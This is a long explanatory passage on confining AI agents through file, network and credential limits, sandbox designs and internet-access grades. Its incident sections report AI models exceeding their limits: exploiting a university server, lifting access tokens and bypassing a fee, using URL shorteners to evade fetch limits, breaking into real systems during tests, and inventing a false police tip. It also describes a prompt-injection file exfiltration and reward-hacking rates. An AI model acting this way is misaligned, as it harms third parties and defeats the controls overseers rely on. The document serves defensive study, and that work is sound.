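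Users can tighten the defaults. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that mark each path as readable, writable or denied. A more specific rule overrides a broader one, and a denial takes precedence when two rules are equally specific. A user can therefore let the agent edit a whole project but deny it access to every file whose name ends in .env, where developers often keep secrets. An agent can normally read whatever the person who starts it can read. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a free tool of the same name that instead runs the agent under a separate user account and shares only the project folder with it.

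A company that runs its coding agent on a server can more simply start a fresh machine that holds only the repository and build tools. Broad read access is then mostly harmless, because the machine holds no other secrets.

Limits on which files an agent can change have to cover files that another program will later run. Codex can edit the source code but not the folders that store its own configuration and Git's hooks, which are commands that Git runs automatically. OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't cover every such file. For example, the agent could alter the project's installed copy of Prettier, a code formatter. If the user's editor runs that copy on every save, the altered program will run outside the sandbox. Git often ignores the folder that contains Prettier, so the edit may not show up in a list of the agent's changes.

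On a server, the company can discard the machine after each task and keep only the proposed code changes. *Tracekit Box* (2026) warns that even these can include unreviewed changes, such as edits to the files that control the build pipeline, which take effect the next time someone uploads code. Those files should be read-only, or edits to them should need separate approval.

### Credentials

An agent with a shell can use a single command to print its environment variables, the values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Conventional advice is to put secrets in these variables so that they aren't written to disk, and NVIDIA considers this reasonable if only the company's own code runs in the container. The testers also found tokens in repositories, configuration files and records of past commands. Where egress controls stopped them from sending a secret over the network,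 they could often persuade the agent to reveal it in the chat, so secrets need to be removed even when the network is blocked.

Thakker treats how long a credential works as a separate question from whether the agent ever holds it. A short-lived token gives a thief less time to use it. In one arrangement in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the agent receives a token that only proves its identity and exchanges it for another that grants access for a very short time. The company can cancel the identity token when the task ends. One of the main disadvantages is that many services don't support the exchange. Thakker also warns against leaving a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens, in the same environment, because a thief who takes both can keep renewing access after each short-lived token expires.

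A proxy can keep the credential away from the agent altogether. Docker's *Credentials* describes a sandbox that contains only a placeholder for the real key. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host computer intercepts it, looks up the key for that destination, adds it to the request and forwards it. GitHub uses such a proxy in its Agentic Workflows, and Anthropic suggests one for deployments that need extra protection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kit for building agents also keeps credentials out of the environment where model-written code runs.

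The proxy hides the key, but the agent can still use it. Thakker lists several ways this goes wrong. If the proxy attaches a credential to any request the agent makes, it is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If it forwards the caller's own token to the next system, the token can be stolen from any system along the way. If all the agents share one credential, nobody can tell from the logs which agent did what. Finally, putting the vault, which stores the secrets, on the same machine as the agent moves the secrets without making them safer.

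OpenSSH's monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which suggests a way to avoid the confused deputy problem. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. An agent with read-only access submits a structured request for an action on GitHub, and a separate process with its own permissions carries it out within configured limits. Giving the deployment agent a proxy that attaches the production key to any request would be almost as dangerous as giving it the key. A service that accepts only a command to release a particular tested version would be much safer.

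### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these limits differently in three products, mainly because their users differ in how well they can supervise an agent.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a container on the company's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that adds a layer between the programs inside and the server's kernel. The files disappear when the session ends, so the agent has no lasting workspace. The agent can't access the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own servers and keep customers separate from one another. This also means the agent can't work on files on the user's disk.

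Claude Code runs on the developer's computer because it needs the developer's files and programs. Its sandbox uses restrictions built into the operating system, which start quickly. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. However, a process outside the sandbox controls whether the restrictions apply to each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command without the restrictions. Anthropic considers this design workable for developers, who can usually read the command they are approving.

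Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because it doesn't expect the office workers who use it to judge shell commands. A virtual machine takes longer to start but gives a stronger boundary. *SideKernel* (2026) classifies sandboxes by where the boundary is, and notes that containers and operating-system sandboxes share the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel still has to get through the boundary around the whole machine.

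At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. It also moved local connectors outside, partly because some need to reach other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal impact on security, since the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. However, users now have to trust the connectors as they would any other software they install.

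The strong boundary also keeps out the company's own security software, which can detect that a virtual machine is running but not what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The company in the running example can use disposable containers or virtual machines for all three agents, since none has to run on an employee's laptop. Many individual developers have less protection. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, and Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) releases prototype tools that run every command from a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) in a separate Linux sandbox with access only to chosen folders and sites.

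### Settings for the three agents

The table gives one way to apply the four limits to the company with the vulnerable library.

| | Research agent | Coding agent | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web search, page reader, form for its report | Shell, file editor, build and test programs | Fixed commands to release, check and restore |
| Machine image | No shell and no company software | Compiler and build tools, on a fresh machine for each task | No shell, only the program that sends the fixed commands |
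| Network | Public internet, with the company's internal addresses blocked | Internal package mirror and code repository only | Release service only |
| Files | Empty temporary folder | One copy of the repository, with pipeline settings and Git hooks read-only | Record of tested versions, read-only |
| Credentials | None for company systems | None on the machine; a proxy attaches a token that can write to one branch | None on the machine; the release service holds the production key |
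| Where the work goes | Report | Pull request for review | Command to the release service, with a log entry |

All three agents also need to reach the model, and a proxy can attach the key for that connection too.

Blocking the research agent from internal addresses is easy to forget, but if its machine is on the company's network, a hostile web page might direct it to an internal service that trusts any request from inside. The coding agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes to the code, so it can propose edits without altering the version the company releases. The research agent never receives the code, even to check whether the company uses the affected function.

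The deployment agent's check should return a pass or fail and perhaps a few measurements, rather than raw logs from the live service. Those logs may contain text typed by customers, which would expose the agent with the most dangerous powers to untrusted content.

### How boundaries have failed

Claude Cowork's network filter let private files out even though it worked as designed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to use the model, so the filter's allowlist included them. A third party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could exploit this with a malicious file in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file storage service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination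 was on its allowlist.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", where it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Approving an address lets an attacker use everything the agent can do there. To fix this, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session. Anthropic's servers couldn't do this check because a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

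Rules about what an agent may do at an address can also help. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that can limit particular kinds of web request as well as whole sites. A rule on request types could have blocked file uploads to Anthropic while allowing calls to the model, if Cowork didn't need uploads for anything else.

A different problem in Claude Code was that some code ran before the protection began. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a developer could download a repository to review a change, and the repository could include a settings file with a command that runs automatically. Claude Code read that file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the command ran without consent. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before it processes such settings.

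Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes failures, disclosed on 30 July 2026, in tests where Claude had to break into fictional computer systems. Claude was told in the prompt that the test environment had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly mistaking them for part of the exercise. In one incident, the model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data.

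Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about 0.004%. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the runs had an accidental connection, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model with one will attack real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, and *Tracekit Box* mentions another sandbox failure that OpenAI reported in September.

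Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of protection. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that configuration before every evaluation, block all outside connections except the one to the model, and keep the key for that connection outside the environment. It also asks them to have the model try to escape before the real tests begin, under close human supervision and without internet access. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say it has no access, because if that claim is false, the model may mistake real systems for simulated ones.

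A coding agent may keep working even if its sandbox fails to start. GitLab warns that if its sandbox lacks the system permissions it needs, the agent's job still runs, but without the network restrictions and with only a warning in the log. Administrators can now make the job fail instead. This setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own machine image, because GitLab only checks whether a program with the sandbox's name is present, and the project controls what that program is.

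## How far does the lack of a compiler, source code or secrets limit exploitation?

If an agent's sandbox fails, the agent can still use only what is on its machine or reachable from it. A company can therefore limit the damage in advance by keeping the compiler, source code and credentials out of the agent's reach. Exploitation means using a flaw in a system to do something its owner has not allowed. Removing any of the three hinders it, but some removals hinder it far more than others.

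An intrusion can have six stages. The intruder, which may be an outsider directing a hijacked agent or the agent itself, finds a weakness, prepares code that exploits it, and runs the code. It then gains further rights on the machine, uses credentials to enter other systems, and moves data out. Few intrusions need every stage, and an intruder with a working password can often skip the first four.

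The entries in this table are engineering judgements, not measurements.

| Stage | No compiler | No source code | No credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | Little effect | Harder, especially in the company's own software | Hides flaws that only a logged-in user can reach |
| Preparing code | Harder, unless the agent has an interpreter or can download programs | Harder to fit the code to its target | Little effect |
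| Running it | No effect on scripts and finished programs | Little effect | Blocks systems that require a login first |
| Gaining rights | Slightly harder | Slightly harder | Harder, with no powerful account to borrow |
| Using credentials | No effect | Removes any keys that programmers left in the code | Prevented, unless the agent finds other credentials |
| Moving data | Little effect | The code itself can't leak | Protects data behind a login, but not data the agent already has |

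### Removing the compiler

The advice to remove compilers is much older than AI agents. The *Guide to General Server Security*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, lists compilers, libraries and development tools among the software to remove from servers that don't need them. NIST prefers removing software to disabling it, because an attacker or a careless administrator could turn it back on. It also argues that every extra service gives attackers another possible way in. This applies more to an email server than to a compiler, which doesn't accept outside connections. Removing a compiler takes away a tool an intruder might use after getting in.

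MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes attackers who deliver source code and compile it on the victim's machine. Security software that looks for malicious programs may overlook source code. The entry lists ten groups and tools that have used or can use this technique. Some attackers bring their own compiler.

MITRE ATT&CK says preventive controls can't easily stop the technique because it relies on ordinary system features. MITRE advises watching for suspicious compiler use instead. Such use is easier to spot on a machine that has no reason to compile anything, since any sign of a compiler there is worth investigating.

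Containers make removing tools such as compilers much more practical. In *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a summary of NIST's Special Publication 800-190 (NIST, 2017), Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) say an image should include only the programs and libraries its application needs. To update the application, developers build and test a new image, then replace the running container. They build the image elsewhere, so the running container rarely needs a compiler or a package manager (a program that downloads and installs other software).

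Harness (2026), which sells software for building and releasing code, has agents that run shell commands in build pipelines. It removes the compiler, package manager and network utilities from the agents' image. It also clears the setuid bits, which let a program run with its owner's rights, often an administrator's, no matter who starts it. Harness compares the result to a workshop with no tools, where an intruder can do nothing.

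That comparison is too generous, because the agent still has a shell. Like Python's interpreter, a shell runs source code without compiling it first. An agent with either one can write and run new programs on a machine without a compiler. If the package manager remains, the agent may be able to install a compiler. If it can download files, it can fetch a program compiled elsewhere. It may also be able to use another computer, as one model did when it ran its calculation on a university's server.

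Removing the compiler limits exploitation only if the company also removes the package manager and any interpreter the job doesn't need, and blocks downloads that could replace them. NVIDIA's rule that agents should write only where files can't be executed also helps, though an interpreter can still run a script stored there. The agent's account must also lack permission to undo these settings.

The research agent in the running example can easily meet these conditions. It has no shell, so it couldn't start a compiler anyway. Removing the compiler mainly helps if a flaw in the page reader lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The coding agent can't meet the conditions because it needs to build and test software.

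### Compiling inside a sandbox

The alternative is to let the agent compile and restrict what the compiled program can do. Monperrus introduced a prototype of this kind in August 2026, in his series of posts *coding-agent*. It "only speaks WebAssembly", a program format first used in web browsers. A WebAssembly program runs inside an engine and can open files or use the network only if the engine gives it access.

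The agent has tools for reading and editing files, but no shell and no Python. It writes programs in Rust and uses one tool to compile them to WebAssembly and another to run them. A program can open only the folders named in the request to run it, and it has no network access. The engine also stops it after a fixed number of instructions, 20 billion by default, so a faulty program can't run forever.

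In this design the compiler does little to help an intruder, because the programs it produces can access almost nothing. The request to run a program also leaves a record of which folders the program could have changed. The text of an ordinary shell command doesn't reliably show this.

The agent chooses the folders, so a control outside the model has to block requests for the wrong ones. The agent's file tools also work outside the WebAssembly engine, so they need their own limits on editing files that other programs run.

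The design also suits some languages better than others. Willison's *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* explains that Rust compiles easily to WebAssembly, whereas Python and JavaScript need a whole interpreter inside the sandbox. Monperrus's agent works best with small packages that don't depend on others. It can't handle packages that run their own scripts during the build, so few companies could use it for their existing software without much extra work.

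### What happens when researchers take tools away

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the same agent with and without a compiler or other build tools. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Patch-to-PoC*. For each of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, they gave an agent the patch that fixed the flaw and the source code from just before the fix. The agent had to write a program that triggered the flaw in a virtual machine, without using the internet.

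They then repeated the experiment, removing one thing at a time. First they removed helper programs that control particular parts of the kernel. Next they removed the debugger, which lets a programmer pause software and inspect its memory. Finally they removed the commit messages, where the kernel's developers describe what each patch does.

| What Pu and colleagues removed | Flaws triggered by GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Flaws triggered by GPT-5.1 Codex |
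|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 47% |
| Helper programs | 46% | 50% |
| Debugger | 55% | 47% |
| Commit messages | 39% | 36% |

Removing the helper programs made no statistically significant difference for either model. The stronger model's ten-point drop may still be partly real, because 100 flaws are too few to detect a modest effect reliably. But when Pu and colleagues ran that model again with nothing removed, it triggered 52% of the flaws, so some of the drop could easily be chance. Without the helper programs, the agents read more source code and wrote their own replacements.

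In this experiment, removing the commit messages reduced the agents' success more than removing software did. The stronger model triggered 23 flaws only when it had the messages and 6 only when it didn't. But the agents could compile throughout, so the result can't show how much a missing compiler would have slowed them.

Tools had a clearer effect in an earlier test. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) tested an agent on security puzzles that are solved by recovering a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agent fully solved 73% of one set of puzzles with richer tools and 61% with only basic command-line tools.

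Scores on such puzzles need some caution because an agent can get a flag without exploiting anything. It might remember a published solution or find the flag in an exposed file. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) checked records of agents' actions in other tests and could confirm exploitation for only 62–87% of the flags the agents recovered. A gap of 12 points could therefore partly reflect a difference in how often agents took shortcuts.

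The best evidence for using a bare image comes from *Shell or Nothing* (2025), which tested ready-made exploit programs. They succeeded 63.3% of the time in a complete environment, but never when the code libraries they relied on were missing. Removing system packages had a smaller effect. An agent that can reach a public package registry may be able to download the missing libraries, so this result also supports blocking downloads.

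These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are probably better at working around missing tools, which is another reason not to rely heavily on an empty image.

### Withholding the source code

The main benefit of keeping source code away from the research agent is that the agent can't leak code it never receives, however capable the model is.

Withholding the code also makes flaws harder to find. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) tested a group of agents that look for flaws and try to exploit them, and found that removing their code-browsing tools consistently lowered their performance. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, agents turned to the source code when other tools were missing, which suggests one reason. An agent with neither the code nor those tools might do much worse than one missing only the tools, but Pu and colleagues didn't test that.

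An intruder without the source code can still find flaws by sending a running service unusual requests and studying the replies, or by examining the finished program if the company distributes it. Much commercial software also includes open-source libraries, whose code anyone can read. In the running example, the vulnerable library is public, so hiding the company's own code does not hide the flaw.

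The public fix can even help an attacker, because it shows which code was wrong. Pu and colleagues' stronger model spent an average of about 19 minutes and $4 per flaw trying to trigger it, including the failures. Triggering a flaw doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the machine, but fixes to the Linux kernel often take dozens of days to reach the versions people use, which gives attackers time to work out how to gain control. Installing the new version quickly protects the company better than hiding its code does.

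Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a system's security should depend on keys and passwords rather than on a secret design, because keys and passwords are easier to protect.

### Withholding the secrets

A missing credential is the strongest of the three limits because it is much harder to replace. An agent without a compiler may find an interpreter, and an agent without the source code can learn about a system by testing it, but an agent can't deduce a properly random key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine trying a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Passwords that people choose, however, are often easy to guess.

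Noyan describes withholding credentials as prevention, in contrast to monitoring, which tries to detect misuse. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until the monitor misses it once, but an agent can't leak a credential it doesn't have, however many attempts the attacker makes or however capable the model is. Something outside the agent has to decide which credentials to issue, though, or an attacker could persuade the agent to request more.

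This is a logical argument about one credential, and it doesn't show that the agent is harmless. Some flaws let an intruder bypass the login, and a credential proxy may let the agent misuse a key it never sees.

The agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it, such as the stray tokens NVIDIA's testers came across or those Claude obtained in one of its accidental break-ins. Withholding the production key from the research agent achieves little if the agent can open a file that contains a copy.

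Harness tested its hardened image by replaying part of a real attack against it. In the original attack, one step printed 709 environment variables, including live database passwords. In the replay, the same step printed 33 variables and no usable credentials. The credentials were unusable because Harness had replaced the real keys with placeholders before the agent started. The missing compiler can't explain this result, because printing variables doesn't require one.

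Harness also tried to get credentials from other places, but the agent's account could not read the files that held the real keys or reach the cloud service that issues new ones. These results are encouraging, but they come from a vendor testing its own product against one known attack.

Limiting the files an agent can see should reduce the number of credentials it finds by accident. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers indirect evidence, because it tests whether agents cheat on their tasks, for example by looking for stored answers. When agents could see only the files a task required, the cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 4.1%, even though they still had a shell and Python. Adding three other safeguards reduced it to 0.8%. Cheating on a test is different from breaking into a system, so these figures can't be used to predict how many intrusions a company would prevent.

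Hiding a credential is also less reliable than never issuing it. Harness's system identifies secrets by variable name, so it could miss a password stored under an unusual name.

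## What harm can a research agent do with internet access and no secrets?

Keeping code, credentials and private files away from the research agent protects the company that owns them, but does much less to protect anyone else. The agent still reads text written by strangers and can send requests to any public website. Meta's Rule of Two permits this combination (properties A and C).

The agent can still misuse other people's systems, reveal private details about the company through its queries, and return false findings, whether a stranger planted them or the model made them up.

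### Misusing other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took during tests and in the company's own work:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have.
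- They worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- They used URL shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits on the tool that fetches pages.

Anthropic's models interfered with other people's assets, but as far as the company knows, no case involved its customers' data or its own internal systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

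During a test, Claude Mythos Preview was using a public analysis tool on a university's website when it ran into an error. It found a flaw in the server's software, ran its own commands on the server and completed the calculation. Removing the compiler from the agent's machine wouldn't have prevented this, because the commands ran on the university's server. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

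The form submissions were closer to mistakes. In one test, an unreleased research model received a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was instructed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. A control that blocked submissions to live websites would have prevented both mistakes, regardless of what the models believed about the page.

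Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its job was to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

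The model's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this weakness in lists of prohibitions. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view.

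Claude Mythos 5 reached restricted data in two cases. In a test where it had to identify the location shown in a photo, it tried to check its guesses on a local government's property map. It couldn't click on the map, so it took access tokens that the site sends to browsers and queried the map's server directly. In the other case, an Anthropic researcher was using the model for a statistics project, and it obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the usual fee.

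The state was Georgia, and the data were voter counts. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude reached only publicly available totals and did not enter the voter registration system or change any records. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Reportedly Accessed Paywalled Georgia Election Data Ahead of Midterms* adds that a Georgia official said the data came from the public hub. Georgia's involvement became public on 25 October, nine days before the midterm elections. The unpaid fee was a small loss, but so close to an election, even a harmless query to an election office's website could damage trust in the vote.

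### How serious were these cases?

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it had already disclosed. It disclosed three of those break-ins in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review missed it because nobody had realised that this set of test runs also had internet access.

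Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that remained. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe. This supports Anthropic's ranking, although the company was judging its own models and used its own model for part of the review.

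"Minimal" seems a fair description of the damage known so far, partly because, according to the Philadelphia police, the false tip went to spam and never reached their Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic did not stop the tip or notice it for ten weeks, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on someone living on that street.

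The White House took a harsher view. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary quotes a statement that refers to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Officials said the same day that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models.

The tasks in the report were ordinary, which may be its most useful finding for someone setting up a research agent. Identifying where a photo was taken and gathering statistics are normal web research. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks for web search, which developers use to compare models, run on the live internet by default. Many of the cases began with a task that was unclear or impossible. A company could therefore reduce the danger by telling its agent that "I couldn't find this" is an acceptable answer, and by checking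 that the agent's tools can do what the task requires. It would still need a limit outside the model.

The report covers only Anthropic's models, so it can't show how often other agents do such things. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 runs of its own hacking tests with live internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8%).

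That percentage doesn't apply to a research agent that reads release notes. The institute was testing hacking ability, had deliberately given the models internet access, and had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The test does show that a model with a hacking task and an open connection may go beyond its permitted targets.

OpenAI's agents have also intruded on government systems. In June 2026 one of them opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Engadget reports that in September OpenAI confirmed other agents had meddled with websites run by the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Opening a private file can be a breach even though it usually changes nothing on the server.

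### What the agent's questions give away

Even a request to read a page sends data out, because the server receives the page's address, including anything the agent has been tricked into adding to it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets Claude read pages, therefore advises developers to use the feature only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Honest websites receive this data too, and Anthropic tells customers that website owners may keep whatever the request passes to them in the address, even when Anthropic keeps nothing.

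One safeguard is to stop the agent from composing web addresses. Willison explains that in Anthropic's chat service, Claude may open only an exact address that the user typed or that its search tool returned. If a hostile page tells Claude to add the user's recent answers to an address and visit it, the software blocks the request, even if the page persuades Claude to try. In July 2026, however, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a loophole and tricked Claude into leaking private details.

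Closing every loophole of this kind is hard because choosing between permitted addresses also conveys information. Suppose an agent never writes its own addresses but may follow any link on a page it has already opened, and an attacker's page has 26 links, one for each letter. Each choice reveals one letter to the attacker, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Three choices can distinguish 26³ = 17,576 possibilities, which is more than enough to identify one of the thousand most widely used libraries.

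Limiting URL length reduces how much data an agent can send in one request, but the agent can still make many requests or get around the limit. Anthropic had limited URL length in some of its fetch tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, and several models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used free URL shorteners to avoid the limit. Using a shortener also reveals the full URL, and so what the agent requested, to the shortening service.

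The research agent has no passwords to reveal, but it can reveal its prompt. In the running example, a careless employee might paste in the name and version of the vulnerable library, an error message containing the names of the company's servers, and a note that the live service can't be updated until Friday. An attacker who got the agent to send out that prompt would learn which library and servers to target, and that the service would stay vulnerable until Friday.

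The agent's search queries can cause a smaller leak without any attacker, because the company that runs the search engine sees them. A series of queries can reveal more than any one of them. If the agent searches for a flaw in a particular version, then for problems with upgrading, and then for ways to reduce the risk without upgrading, the search provider could easily conclude that the agent's owner is running the vulnerable version and hasn't fixed it. Using a separate company account for research hides the agent's name from the websites it visits, but the search provider can still link the queries.

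The company can reduce the leak by asking broader questions. The research agent might collect every recent advisory for a widely used group of libraries, and a program inside the company could pick out the ones that apply. Public databases of known flaws are especially suitable because anyone can download them in full. Broad questions cost more and produce longer reports, and they don't work for an unusual error that has to be described exactly. Before sending a question about such an error, somebody should remove the names of servers, customers and internal projects. It's sensible to assume that a stranger will read every prompt sent to this agent.

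### False and planted findings

A web page can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Suppose someone publishes a fake advisory claiming that version 4.3 of the library fixes the flaw, when the real fix is in 4.4. An agent that believes the page and reports 4.3 has done what its user asked. The low attack success rates for recent Claude models measure how often the models follow hostile instructions, not how often they believe false claims.

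The attacker may want the company to keep using a vulnerable version, or to install a package whose name resembles the real one. Checking a second website helps only if it has its own evidence, but many pages about a security flaw repeat the same notice. For a library, the maintainers' release notes are usually better evidence than several articles, though an attacker who has taken over the maintainers' account can falsify the notes too.

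Models also make things up. In the false police tip, the model invented a witness's memory and referred to a description that the page didn't give. It was filling in a form with plausible content, and a research agent may do the same when its report has a space for "version that fixes the flaw" and no page gives the answer. The company should at least require the address of the supporting page and a short quotation, so that a person or an ordinary program can check that the words appear there. That check catches invented evidence but doesn't show whether a real page is true. This limitation matters most when the report goes to an agent that can change the code.

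### Four grades of internet access

"Internet access" can mean anything from reading saved pages to operating a browser on live sites. The table divides it into four grades. The grades and the harms are judgements based on how the tools work and on the incidents above.

| Access | Research it allows | Harm it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stored collection of pages | Questions that saved pages can answer, and practice in searching and browsing | Old, false or planted pages can mislead the agent; live websites are safe unless it escapes |
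| Search results only | Finding recent pages and reading short extracts from them | Queries reveal the owner's interests to the search provider; extracts can mislead |
| Fetching live pages | Reading complete advisories, release notes, documents and discussions | Addresses can carry data out; the agent can overload a site, exploit a flaw in it or reach restricted data |
| Full browser | Using interactive maps, databases and pages that need clicks or typed input | The agent can also submit forms, post messages, open accounts and place orders |

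Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of indexed and saved web pages that OpenAI built for training its models. Agents can browse these pages without touching live websites. Like the index that Codex searches, the collection leaves out the newest pages, whether hostile or useful. A planted page can still mislead an agent if OpenAI saved it in the collection.

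An agent that sees only search results still doesn't send requests to hostile sites. The results are enough to find out whether a new version exists, but they may not show which functions it renamed, because an extract may leave out the relevant sentence.

Fetching a web page can do harm because the website's code determines what happens when a request arrives. Under web standards, a request to fetch a page should change nothing, but some sites don't follow this rule, which is why opening a link in an email can be enough to cancel a subscription. A request can also exploit a flaw in the software that handles it. Limiting which sites the agent may fetch from protects the company more than allowing the agent only to read.

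The photo test shows another difficulty with relying on these grades. Claude couldn't click on the property map, so it took the tokens and queried the server. A person with an ordinary browser would probably have clicked on the map and found the answer legitimately. Giving an agent less access can therefore lead it to do something worse if its remaining access allows it. It's safer to remove the task along with the tool, or to block any remaining tools from reaching addresses the task doesn't need.

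Very little research requires submitting a form, though searching some public databases and signing up for certain documents do. A company that needs this can allow the form on one named site and require a person to approve any other. Approval requests should be rare enough that people keep reading them.

To research the vulnerable library, the agent needs search and the ability to fetch pages from a few sites, including the maintainers' site, the main advisory databases and the library's user forum. It doesn't need a full browser. If an important page is somewhere else, the agent can ask for access to that site. This is slower than open access, and the agent may miss a useful warning on an obscure blog.

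### Cutting off the live internet

After finding the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for cybersecurity evaluations and some other high-risk ones. The cutoff will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like this. The company has also stopped running some public tests, switched to offline versions of others, and restricted its fetch tool.

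Anthropic has also added automatic checks. In August it described a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier finds one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By October the company had built tools to detect and block the newer kinds of behaviour, and most evaluations and internal uses of its most capable models now run with them. When Anthropic tested these tools on the reported cases, they blocked every one. The test was necessary but weak, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like and the next model may find another way around a restriction. The company is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions.

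The obvious objection to using only saved pages is that models need the web to be useful. People use research agents to find answers in places they haven't looked, so nobody can save all the right pages in advance. A test on saved pages also shows less about how a model will behave when a real site fails to load or asks for a fee. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products. If a model is tested only on saved pages, customers may be the first to see how it behaves on live ones.

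OpenAI's experience partly answers this objection. The company announced on 23 October that it had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, and says neither training nor most evaluation needs it. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said its models can still learn to browse, search and use applications with saved pages. Saved pages make sense for training because OpenAI chooses the tasks and can save the pages they need, but a customer's research agent has to answer questions that nobody chose in advance.

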